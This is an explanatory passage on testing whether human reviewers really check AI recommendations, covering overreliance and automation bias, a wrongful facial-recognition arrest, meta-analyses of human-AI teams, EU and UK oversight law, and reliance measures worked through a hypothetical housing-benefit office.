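# Testing whether an AI system supports human judgement: user studies, behaviour review and decision-pattern analysis

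## What it means for an AI system to support human judgement

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A model scores a loan application, marks a shadow on a scan or suggests a name for a face in a photograph, and an official, a doctor or a detective decides what to do. Organisations often defend this arrangement by saying that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Evaluators can test whether this happens by running experiments in which some of the advice is wrong, interviewing and watching users, and analysing the decisions recorded in case files.

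A police investigation in North Dakota gives an idea of what these tests look for. In the spring of 2025, someone with a fake US Army ID withdrew thousands of dollars from bank accounts in and around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service with a database of billions of photos from the internet. The software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, as a possible match. West Fargo shared the lead with Fargo. An officer then looked at Lipps's social media, decided that she was a good enough match and obtained a warrant, according to her lawyer in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, some of it possibly over a separate probation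 matter, before bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts and the charges were dropped, according to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

The software had produced a lead, and the detectives were responsible for checking it. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the banks' surveillance photos, when it had run only the picture on the ID, which could show anyone (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). West Fargo's detectives had the same match and concluded that they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody in their case. The departments were investigating different incidents, which limits the comparison, but how people used the match still made the difference between jailing Lipps and charging nobody.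 ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Lipps among people US police arrested after false face matches.

### Reliance, trust and bias

*Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output. The Fargo police relied on the match when they used it to seek a warrant. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* requires more than a low rate of either error. The person has to tell right output from wrong and accept or reject it accordingly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will make good decisions most of the time, but is merely complying and will accept the system's next error too.

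Reliance also differs from trust, although people use the words interchangeably. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk. A clerk with forty files to close by Friday may follow a tool she thinks little of, while another may praise the tool in a staff survey but check every line it produces. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

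*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two forms. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction.

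Automation bias is only one possible cause of overreliance. The Lipps case has two rival explanations. According to Zibolski, the detectives misunderstood which photographs the software had searched. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises Lipps's lawsuit, which alleges that she plainly did not look like the woman in the surveillance footage and differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos. If the lawsuit is right, somebody had evidence against the match and relied on it anyway. Clearer information about what a match is based on would help prevent the misunderstanding Zibolski describes, but it would do little to stop someone from disregarding contrary evidence.

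A *safeguard* is any feature, rule or training meant to prevent overreliance. Fargo introduced several after the arrest: a ban on using other police departments' facial recognition, training in how to read a match, and a monthly review of all facial recognition identifications by a senior officer. Each rests on a guess about why the detectives accepted the match, and that guess can't be checked without observing how detectives behave once the safeguard is in place.

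### Why the model's accuracy does not settle the matter

An AI system's accuracy, which buyers usually ask about, is a poor guide to how well people will decide with its help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people from one participant pool did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the AI helped them, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either managed separately. This second result is called *complementarity*. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging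 when to trust themselves over the AI, which would explain the difference between the tasks, though the experiment did not test this directly.

People with an accurate AI adviser can do worse than they would by accepting all its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected its advice on 30.5 percent of trials, with right advice rejected on 20.8 percent and wrong advice on only 9.7 percent. They accepted wrong advice on about another 15 percent. As a result, they responded correctly to the advice on roughly 64 percent of trials, when accepting all of it would have given 75 percent. As a group, they overrelied on the AI by accepting wrong advice and underrelied on it by rejecting right advice, and a single accuracy figure would not have shown either problem.

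The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that these examples reflect a wider pattern. It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expresses each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But on the measures these researchers used, the combination did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

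Results varied widely around the average, and two factors explain part of the variation. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Results also depended on the type of task, with a loss of 0.27 when people chose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when they produced open-ended content, although that gain could be chance because it rests on only 34 comparisons. Most of the oversight jobs that worry regulators involve fixed options, such as whether to approve or refuse, or to flag or clear.

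Most of these experiments predate the spread of generative AI, but a later synthesis by the same three researchers found similar results in studies of it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A weakness of this synthesis is that AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step.

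The more important limitation may be that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the underlying studies include a measurement of the AI working alone. Most experiments on AI assistance can therefore show that the tool helped people, but not whether people improved on what the tool would have done alone. Organisations claim that people do make this improvement when they put a person in charge of catching errors.

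An organisation cannot assume that a good model and a competent member of staff will make good decisions together, so it has to measure their joint performance. These findings do not justify removing people. The law sometimes requires a human decision, and the experiments measure accuracy, speed or quality but not things like accountability that a human decision-maker may provide.

### What happens when people gain the power to intervene

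The studies above compare people with and without AI, whereas *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) examined what changes when a person supervises an automated decision. The 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each prediction came with a short profile of the student and a recommendation. Participants chose whether the recommendation should come from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. The experimenters had selected the recommendations so that those from the two sources were almost identical. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

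Participants who could not adjust anything chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points, so oversight made people more willing to use the algorithm. It also slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

That loss, 0.6 of a percentile, is small. The pattern of the corrections is more troubling. A supervisor's most important job is to stop big errors, but these supervisors were a little less likely to correct them. They adjusted 60 percent of the recommendations with large errors (26 percentiles or more off the truth) and 64 percent of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments to the badly wrong recommendations than to the others. Overall, they changed 63 percent of recommendations, which a manager might easily take for diligent review, and they reported more confidence in their predictions than the participants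 who had no say.

This result may not carry over to all real oversight, because the participants were not experts and saw exactly the same profile as the model did. Both will misjudge a student who does far better than her profile suggests, since nothing on the screen would alert the supervisor. Many real reviewers know things that the model does not, for instance because they can telephone the applicant. The experiment is best read as a warning that human judgement may add very little in one common set-up, where the reviewer gets the model's inputs, the model's answer and a button to change it.

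### Where the practice comes from

Concern about how people use automated advisers long predates today's AI. Aircraft had early autopilots within ten years of the first powered flight, and as automation took over routine flying, the pilot's job shifted towards supervising it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed terms for what goes wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the basic distinction to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called excessive reliance on automation *misuse* and insufficient reliance *disuse*, and treated them as opposite failures.

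Kahn and colleagues compare two similar American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Army guidance favoured running Patriot in automatic mode, and critics said that the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator approved an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

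The US Navy taught its crews to put human decisions first. In 1988 the AEGIS system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Telling people to be sceptical of the system had not stopped them from disregarding it when it was right. An evaluator who looks only for overreliance would miss this kind of error, and a safeguard that makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, could make it more likely.

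Accident investigations explain single events after the fact. To study reliance systematically, researchers use a method from psychology, where experiments had long tested how people take advice from one another. In the *judge-advisor* design, one participant (the judge) makes a decision with help from an advisor, a role now given to an AI. Usually the judge answers first, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The resulting *two-step record* of the first judgement, the advice and the final decision shows whether the advice changed the person's mind and whether the change was for the better. Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step procedure of this kind in 20 of their 22 experiments. They also found that 20 of the 22 used novices, so researchers know much more about how newcomers handle AI advice than about how experienced caseworkers or radiologists do.

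Some earlier experiments found *algorithm aversion*, in which people abandon a useful algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Others found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Both results are probably real, and which one appears seems to depend on the task, what people know about the system and how much control they keep. It is therefore risky to apply a conclusion from someone else's experiment to a new workplace.

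### The evidence an evaluator can gather

Evaluators draw on three kinds of evidence. Controlled studies, in which the researcher decides when the advice is wrong, can show whether the advice or a safeguard changes what people decide. In one such study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with AI support, and wrong support affected their judgements. What users say and do under observation can show why they accept or reject advice, including false beliefs like the one in Fargo about which photographs the software had searched. Records of live decisions can show how often people depart from the advice under real workloads and stakes, although they often do not show whether the advice was right.

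## Stating what people should contribute and what counts as failure

Before an organisation can test whether its staff exercise judgement, it has to write down what they are supposed to contribute, as a claim that evidence could prove wrong. "Caseworkers reject at least half of the wrong recommendations they see" is such a claim, because a study might find that they reject only a fifth. "A caseworker reviews every recommendation" is too weak, because it stays true even when the caseworker glances at the screen and clicks accept.

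The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many organisations deploy a system without clear rules on when staff should intervene. Staff may not even know whether they are allowed to challenge it. The EDPS draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that people supervising automation tend to get an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not automate. Bainbridge thought one of these tasks, checking that the machine does its job well, was impossible, because an operator is badly placed to check a machine that was installed to do the job better than they can.

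### A housing-benefit office

Bainbridge's problem arises in a hypothetical office that decides claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Twenty caseworkers handle 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends yes or no on each claim and is right 90 percent of the time, while caseworkers working alone are right 80 percent of the time. A caseworker makes every final decision, and the managers tell the public that caseworkers will catch the AI's mistakes. Privately, the managers worry that caseworkers are accepting recommendations without checking them. As a safeguard, they propose requiring caseworkers to write down a reason before accepting a recommendation.

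Each caseworker gets 500 claims a month, or about 25 per working day, which leaves roughly 18 minutes per claim. The AI gets 1,000 of the month's claims wrong, so caseworkers who accepted everything would too. If they ignored it, they would get 2,000 wrong. If their job is to catch errors, they have to bring the total below 1,000.

That is harder than it sounds, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one. Rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a right decision, and rejecting a right one produces a wrong decision. If caseworkers reject a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *r* of the right ones, the number of right decisions is:

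9,000 × (1 − *r*) + 1,000 × *c*

Caseworkers with the AI's advice will outperform the AI alone, which would get 9,000 cases right, only if the share of its errors they catch (*c*) is more than nine times the share of its good advice they reject (*r*). If they catch half of its errors, rejecting 5.6 percent of its good advice would cancel out the benefit.

The caseworkers' 80 percent accuracy doesn't show whether they can catch the AI's errors, because it leaves open which claims they get wrong. Working alone, they might be right on all 1,000 claims that the AI gets wrong and on 7,000 of the rest, which would make them potentially excellent at catching its errors. Or they might be wrong on all 1,000, perhaps because the same confusing tenancy agreements mislead both people and software, and right on 8,000 of the rest. Their accuracy would be 80 percent in either case, but in the second, a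 safeguard that made them consult their own judgement would catch none of the AI's errors.

### Four kinds of contribution

Besides catching errors, caseworkers might add information that the AI lacks, make choices that depend on values, or take responsibility for the decision, and each of these jobs needs its own test.

To test whether caseworkers catch the AI's errors, an evaluator needs claims with known answers, where the file contains the evidence against any wrong recommendation. For example, the AI might read a weekly wage as a monthly one when the payslip in the file shows it is weekly. The evaluator counts how many wrong and how many correct recommendations caseworkers reject, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error.

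Adding information is different, because the AI may read the file perfectly and still be wrong. For example, the claimant's partner may have moved out last week without anyone updating the form. A test that used only the file would penalise caseworkers for missing something they couldn't have seen. A fairer test gives them a way to find the missing fact, such as an actor who plays the claimant on the telephone. The evaluator records whether the caseworker rings and whether the answer changes the decision.

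When a decision depends on values, there may be no error to catch. If the office may backdate benefit for people who had a good reason to claim late, two conscientious caseworkers could disagree about whether a bereavement eight months ago qualifies. The EDPS recommends giving staff criteria for judging such decisions, but criteria will not always produce a single right answer. An evaluator can still show comparable groups of caseworkers the same claim with opposite recommendations and measure how much their decisions differ. If the office says that caseworkers make this choice themselves, a large difference counts as failure, even though nobody can identify a particular decision as wrong.

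People should also be able to answer for the decision. A caseworker who signs a refusal letter should be able to explain it to the claimant and should have had the power to decide otherwise. An evaluator can ask caseworkers to justify a sample of their decisions without citing the AI's recommendation, and can find out what happens to staff who override it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Testing these employees' accuracy outside their normal working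 conditions could have produced reassuring results, because it would have removed the pressure that kept them from using their judgement.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people who have responsibility without power "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. An office that wants caseworkers to answer for decisions should therefore count it as a failure if they can't realistically change those decisions.

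### Where overreliance is most likely

Once an organisation has decided what people should contribute, it needs to know where they are most likely to fall short. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025) wrote for product teams, lists questions for finding this out. Microsoft designed it for generative AI that draws on a reliable source such as a database or search results, but most of the questions also apply to a yes-or-no recommendation.

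How well people catch an AI's mistakes depends partly on what kinds it makes, how often they happen and how hard they are to notice. The housing office's AI makes 1,000 mistakes a month, so each caseworker sees about 50, or two or three a day. A lower error rate would give caseworkers fewer chances to go wrong, but Microsoft points out that rare mistakes may be harder to detect. A caseworker who saw two a year might well stop looking for them. Some kinds of mistake are also harder to notice than others. Anyone who opens the payslip can spot a misread wage, but the AI's summary won't show that it failed to consider a document. Before the office sets a target for catching mistakes, it should find out which kinds its system makes by checking a sample of recommendations against carefully decided claims.

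The next step is to consider the harm that accepting a mistake could cause. A family wrongly refused housing benefit may fall behind with the rent and lose their home, while one wrongly awarded it may later have to pay back money they have already spent. Microsoft suggests imagining the newspaper headline if users relied on a faulty product. For this office, it might be "Family evicted after council software misread payslip". That is a better guide to what needs testing than a phrase like "suboptimal outcomes".

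The framework also covers differences between users. Its risk factors include little knowledge of AI, little expertise in the subject, unfamiliarity with the task and high general trust in AI. New recruits to the housing office could have all of these, and an average would hide their difficulties. If 15 experienced caseworkers catch 70 percent of the errors and five recruits catch 20 percent, the office catches 57.5 percent overall, assuming everyone gets the same mix of claims. Claimants whose files go to recruits would still have most errors missed.

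The answers to these questions describe the risk, but they don't set how many errors a caseworker must catch, and they can't show that a remedy works. Microsoft warns that many remedies backfire, since even incorrect explanations can increase trust, and merely displaying sources can make people trust an answer more. The housing office's written reason could also backfire if caseworkers learn to paste in "documents consistent with recommendation" and feel that they have checked.

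### Legal requirements

Organisations often introduce human review because the law requires it, but the law only partly defines what counts as success.

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include some systems that control access to essential public services, so a housing-benefit tool in the EU would probably count as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee such a system effectively. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of "automation bias". Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, here the housing office, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

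These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes public services, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but this exemption is temporary for public authorities and their suppliers, who must comply by 2 August 2030. The technical standards meant to spell out the duties are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updates, the standards bodies had published one by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

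Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated when no person played a "meaningful" part in it, and requires special safeguards when such a decision significantly affects someone. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. A legal commentary published by Chambers interprets the test as requiring someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. An organisation could formally meet that requirement with a caseworker who has the authority but never uses it.

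The EDPS goes further than either law, though its paper gives practical advice, not legal interpretation. It calls oversight "meaningful" when active human involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is effectively making the decisions itself. It also sees an urgent need for standard measures of how well human oversight performs, which would give regulators a firmer requirement to enforce than the presence of a person.

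### What the AI Act leaves unclear

Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this leaves several questions unresolved, including who is responsible. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which the deployer largely controls. A software company, for example, can't give the housing office's caseworkers more than 18 minutes per claim. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think that deployers should share the duty, and that courts could plausibly read Article 26 that way.

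Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat notifying people as enough to meet the duty. A pop-up telling caseworkers that people tend to over-rely on AI would arguably make them aware of the problem, even if it changed none of their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and that requirement would be meaningless if providers never checked whether their measures work.

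Proving a violation would be difficult even on their reading. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake unaided. Showing a pattern requires many decisions, and recreating the workplace in an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at the training materials or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

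Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. They borrow a hiring example in which the provider treats selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the AI picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have equalised the rates. An overseer could reasonably conclude that nothing unfair had happened, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who let the AI's selection stand was biased towards the machine or exercising judgement.

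The Act can be partly defended for not prescribing particular remedies for automation bias. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the bias and what cures it, so the law might have prescribed the wrong remedies. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge this uncertainty and propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including when they rely on it too little. Otherwise, providers might protect themselves by casting doubt on every output, and people would start rejecting good advice.

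Proof is also easier for an organisation testing its own staff than for a court looking back at one case. If the housing office chooses claims whose answers are already settled, it knows which recommendations are wrong. It can then measure what caseworkers do across hundreds of decisions without proving what anyone was thinking. This doesn't help with value choices like the backdated claim, where Laux and Ruschemeier's objection still applies. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost, and they offer a checklist of known causes and remedies as an alternative. A checklist would be cheaper, but completing it wouldn't show the housing office whether its caseworkers catch errors.

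The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not resolve any of this and did not reword Article 14 or Article 26. They weakened the related duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission's guidelines on applying the high-risk rules may eventually clarify what awareness involves.

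Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties under Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has formal power to decide otherwise. Evidence of how caseworkers respond to wrong advice would therefore be useful to the housing office's lawyers as well as its managers.

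### A pass criterion for the written reason

Since neither the AI Act nor the British legislation sets a number, the housing office has to choose its own, and it should do so before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers who like the written reason will be tempted to call whatever they find a success. For error-catching, they might commit to this:

> When caseworkers must give a written reason, they reject at least 60 percent of wrong recommendations and no more than 4 percent of right ones. They also make at least 100 more right decisions per 10,000 claims than caseworkers who see the same advice but don't have to give a written reason.

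The limits in the first sentence together determine whether the office does better than it would by accepting every recommendation. In a normal month, rejecting 60 percent of wrong recommendations would fix 600 errors, and rejecting 4 percent of right ones would introduce 360. The office would make 9,240 right decisions, 240 more than if it had accepted everything. The limit on rejecting right recommendations is especially important because only acceptance requires a written reason, so a caseworker in a hurry can avoid writing one by rejecting the recommendation.

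The second sentence is there because the safeguard could meet both limits in the first sentence and still fail, if caseworkers would have done nearly as well without it. Suppose that without it they reject 40 percent of wrong recommendations and 2 percent of right ones, which gives 9,220 right decisions a month. With the safeguard, they would catch 200 more of the AI's errors but also reject 180 more of its good recommendations, for a net gain of 20 right decisions. They would also have to write about 9,040 reasons. At two minutes each, that is about 300 hours, or 15 hours of writing per extra right decision.

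The figures of 60, 4 and 100 are judgements, and another office could defend different ones. This office should also report wrong refusals and wrong awards separately, because caseworkers could reach 60 percent by catching nearly all the wrong awards while missing most of the wrong refusals. The criterion treats the two as equally bad, which they may not be. New recruits need their own result for the reason given earlier. The managers should decide in advance what to do if the study is too small to give a clear answer. Since they tell the public that caseworkers catch the AI's mistakes, they should stop saying so if the result is unclear, until they have better evidence.

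## Measures of reliance and what each one misses

The housing office's pass criterion counts how many right and wrong recommendations caseworkers reject. These counts don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation may have given up her own right answer, or she may have made the same mistake without it. To tell which, the office needs a two-step record that includes her judgement before she saw the advice.

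### Eight kinds of decision

On a yes-or-no claim, the caseworker's first judgement, the AI's advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. Suppose the office gives its caseworkers 400 test claims whose answers it already knows. The AI's advice is right on 300 and wrong on 100. Before seeing the advice, caseworkers are right on 80 percent of the claims in each group (240 of the 300 and 80 of the 100).

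Then they see the advice. On 60 claims their first answer was wrong and the advice is right, and they switch to the right answer on 45 of these. On 80 claims their first answer was right and the advice is wrong, and they keep their answer on 48 of these and change it on the other 32. On the remaining 260 claims the advice matches their first answer, and they keep it.

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying these combinations in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments took the *traditional* view, which compares the advice with the final decision and leaves out the first judgement. Any decision that is neither overreliance nor underreliance counts as appropriate. Another ten took the *appropriateness* view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It covers only cases where the first judgement and the advice differ.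 The last two took the *dominance* view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed to study how strongly technology influences its users, for better or worse.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Claims | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 240 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
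| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 48 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 32 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
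| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The three views differ most on the 20 claims where caseworkers and the AI made the same mistake. On the traditional view, these are overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out, because when all three answers are the same, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. On the dominance view, they have a separate label, and "detrimental overreliance" applies only to the 32 claims where caseworkers gave up a right answer.

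The dominance labels can also mislead. On 45 claims, caseworkers switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, which most people would call a success. Under the dominance view, this is "beneficial overreliance", because "overreliance" there means only that the person moved to the AI's answer. The same term can therefore refer to opposite outcomes in two papers.

Which count to use depends on the question. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone into a mistake or she could not have solved the case alone. If the office wants to know how much harm the advice did, the 32 claims are the relevant count. The traditional count of 52 is the right test of its managers' public promise that caseworkers will catch the AI's mistakes, because caseworkers missed the other 20 as well.

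### Accuracy, agreement and switching

The simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = right final decisions ÷ all decisions

Caseworkers end up right on 240 + 45 + 48 = 333 of the 400 claims, or 83 percent. This is complementarity, because the result is better than both the 80 percent that people scored alone and the AI's 75 percent.

On a yes-or-no task, the traditional measure of "appropriate reliance" equals accuracy, because the cases it counts as appropriate are those that end in a right decision. It can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations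 on acceptance did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

Researchers also count how often people end up with the AI's answer:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Here it is 337 ÷ 400, or 84 percent. That overstates reliance, because on 260 of those claims the caseworker had reached the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice.

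Two medical studies reanalysed in *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, show that doctors can agree with an AI about equally often but differ in how often they change their minds. In one, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 120 knee scans, and their final diagnoses matched the AI's 71 percent of the time. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-ray images, and theirs matched 72 percent of the time. But the radiologists changed their minds on only 6 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the orthopaedists. The radiologists also kept a wrong first diagnosis far more often than they switched to right advice, even though the AI was about as accurate as they were. Measuring only agreement would have missed this underreliance. The X-ray figures come from very few people and images, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

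To see whether advice changes minds, researchers look only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ first judgements that differ from the advice

Caseworkers first disagreed with the AI on 140 claims (60 + 80) and switched to its answer on 77 of them (45 + 32), a switch fraction of 55 percent. The advice clearly influenced them, but the switch fraction doesn't show that 45 of the switches were improvements and 32 were mistakes.

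Numerical answers, such as a claimant's weekly income, need a different measure, because people can move part of the way:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a caseworker first estimates an income at £200, the AI estimates £300 and she settles on £250, the weight is 0.5. The weight is the same whether the true income is £300 and the advice helped her, or £200 and the advice misled her. On a yes-or-no claim, the measure records only whether she switched.

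### Measures that take account of right and wrong

Overreliance and underreliance, as rates, show how people respond to each kind of advice:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Caseworkers accepted 52 (32 + 20) of the 100 wrong recommendations, so the overreliance rate is 52 percent. They rejected 15 of the 300 correct ones, so the underreliance rate is 5 percent.

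Other researchers use the same words for different fractions. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis list, overreliance is only the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. That would give the housing office 32 ÷ 140, or 23 percent. The office's 52 percent and another organisation's 23 percent could therefore describe identical behaviour.

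Schemmer and colleagues' two measures use the first judgement to separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person needed the AI's help:

RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where she needed to resist it:

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

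RAIR is 45 ÷ 60, or 75 percent, and RSR is 48 ÷ 80, or 60 percent. Neither means much without the other, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, and someone who never switches has the reverse. A caseworker who switched at random on 55 percent of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 55 percent and an RSR of about 45 percent. The two rates add up to about 100 percent for anyone who switches at random, however often they do it. The caseworkers' rates add up to 135 percent, so they had some ability to tell when the AI was right.

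Campagner and colleagues point out that both measures use only part of the data, which makes them less precise. The office's RSR comes from 80 of its 400 claims, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, in which the AI may reassure someone who is wrong and had doubts. Campagner and colleagues try to include these cases by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count a fall in confidence as a good response when the person and the AI are both wrong, even though the decision doesn't change.

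### Why the test flattered the caseworkers

Caseworkers with the AI scored 83 percent in the test, better than either the AI or caseworkers alone. But the office has to correct for the AI's higher error rate in the test before concluding that the human check works on live claims. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the test claims and is wrong on only a tenth of live ones. Making errors more common let the office observe 100 of them without testing 1,000 claims.

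Caseworkers ended up right on 95 percent of the claims with right advice (285 of 300) and 48 percent of those with wrong advice (48 of 100). If these rates hold in live work, their accuracy will be:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 48 = 90.3 percent

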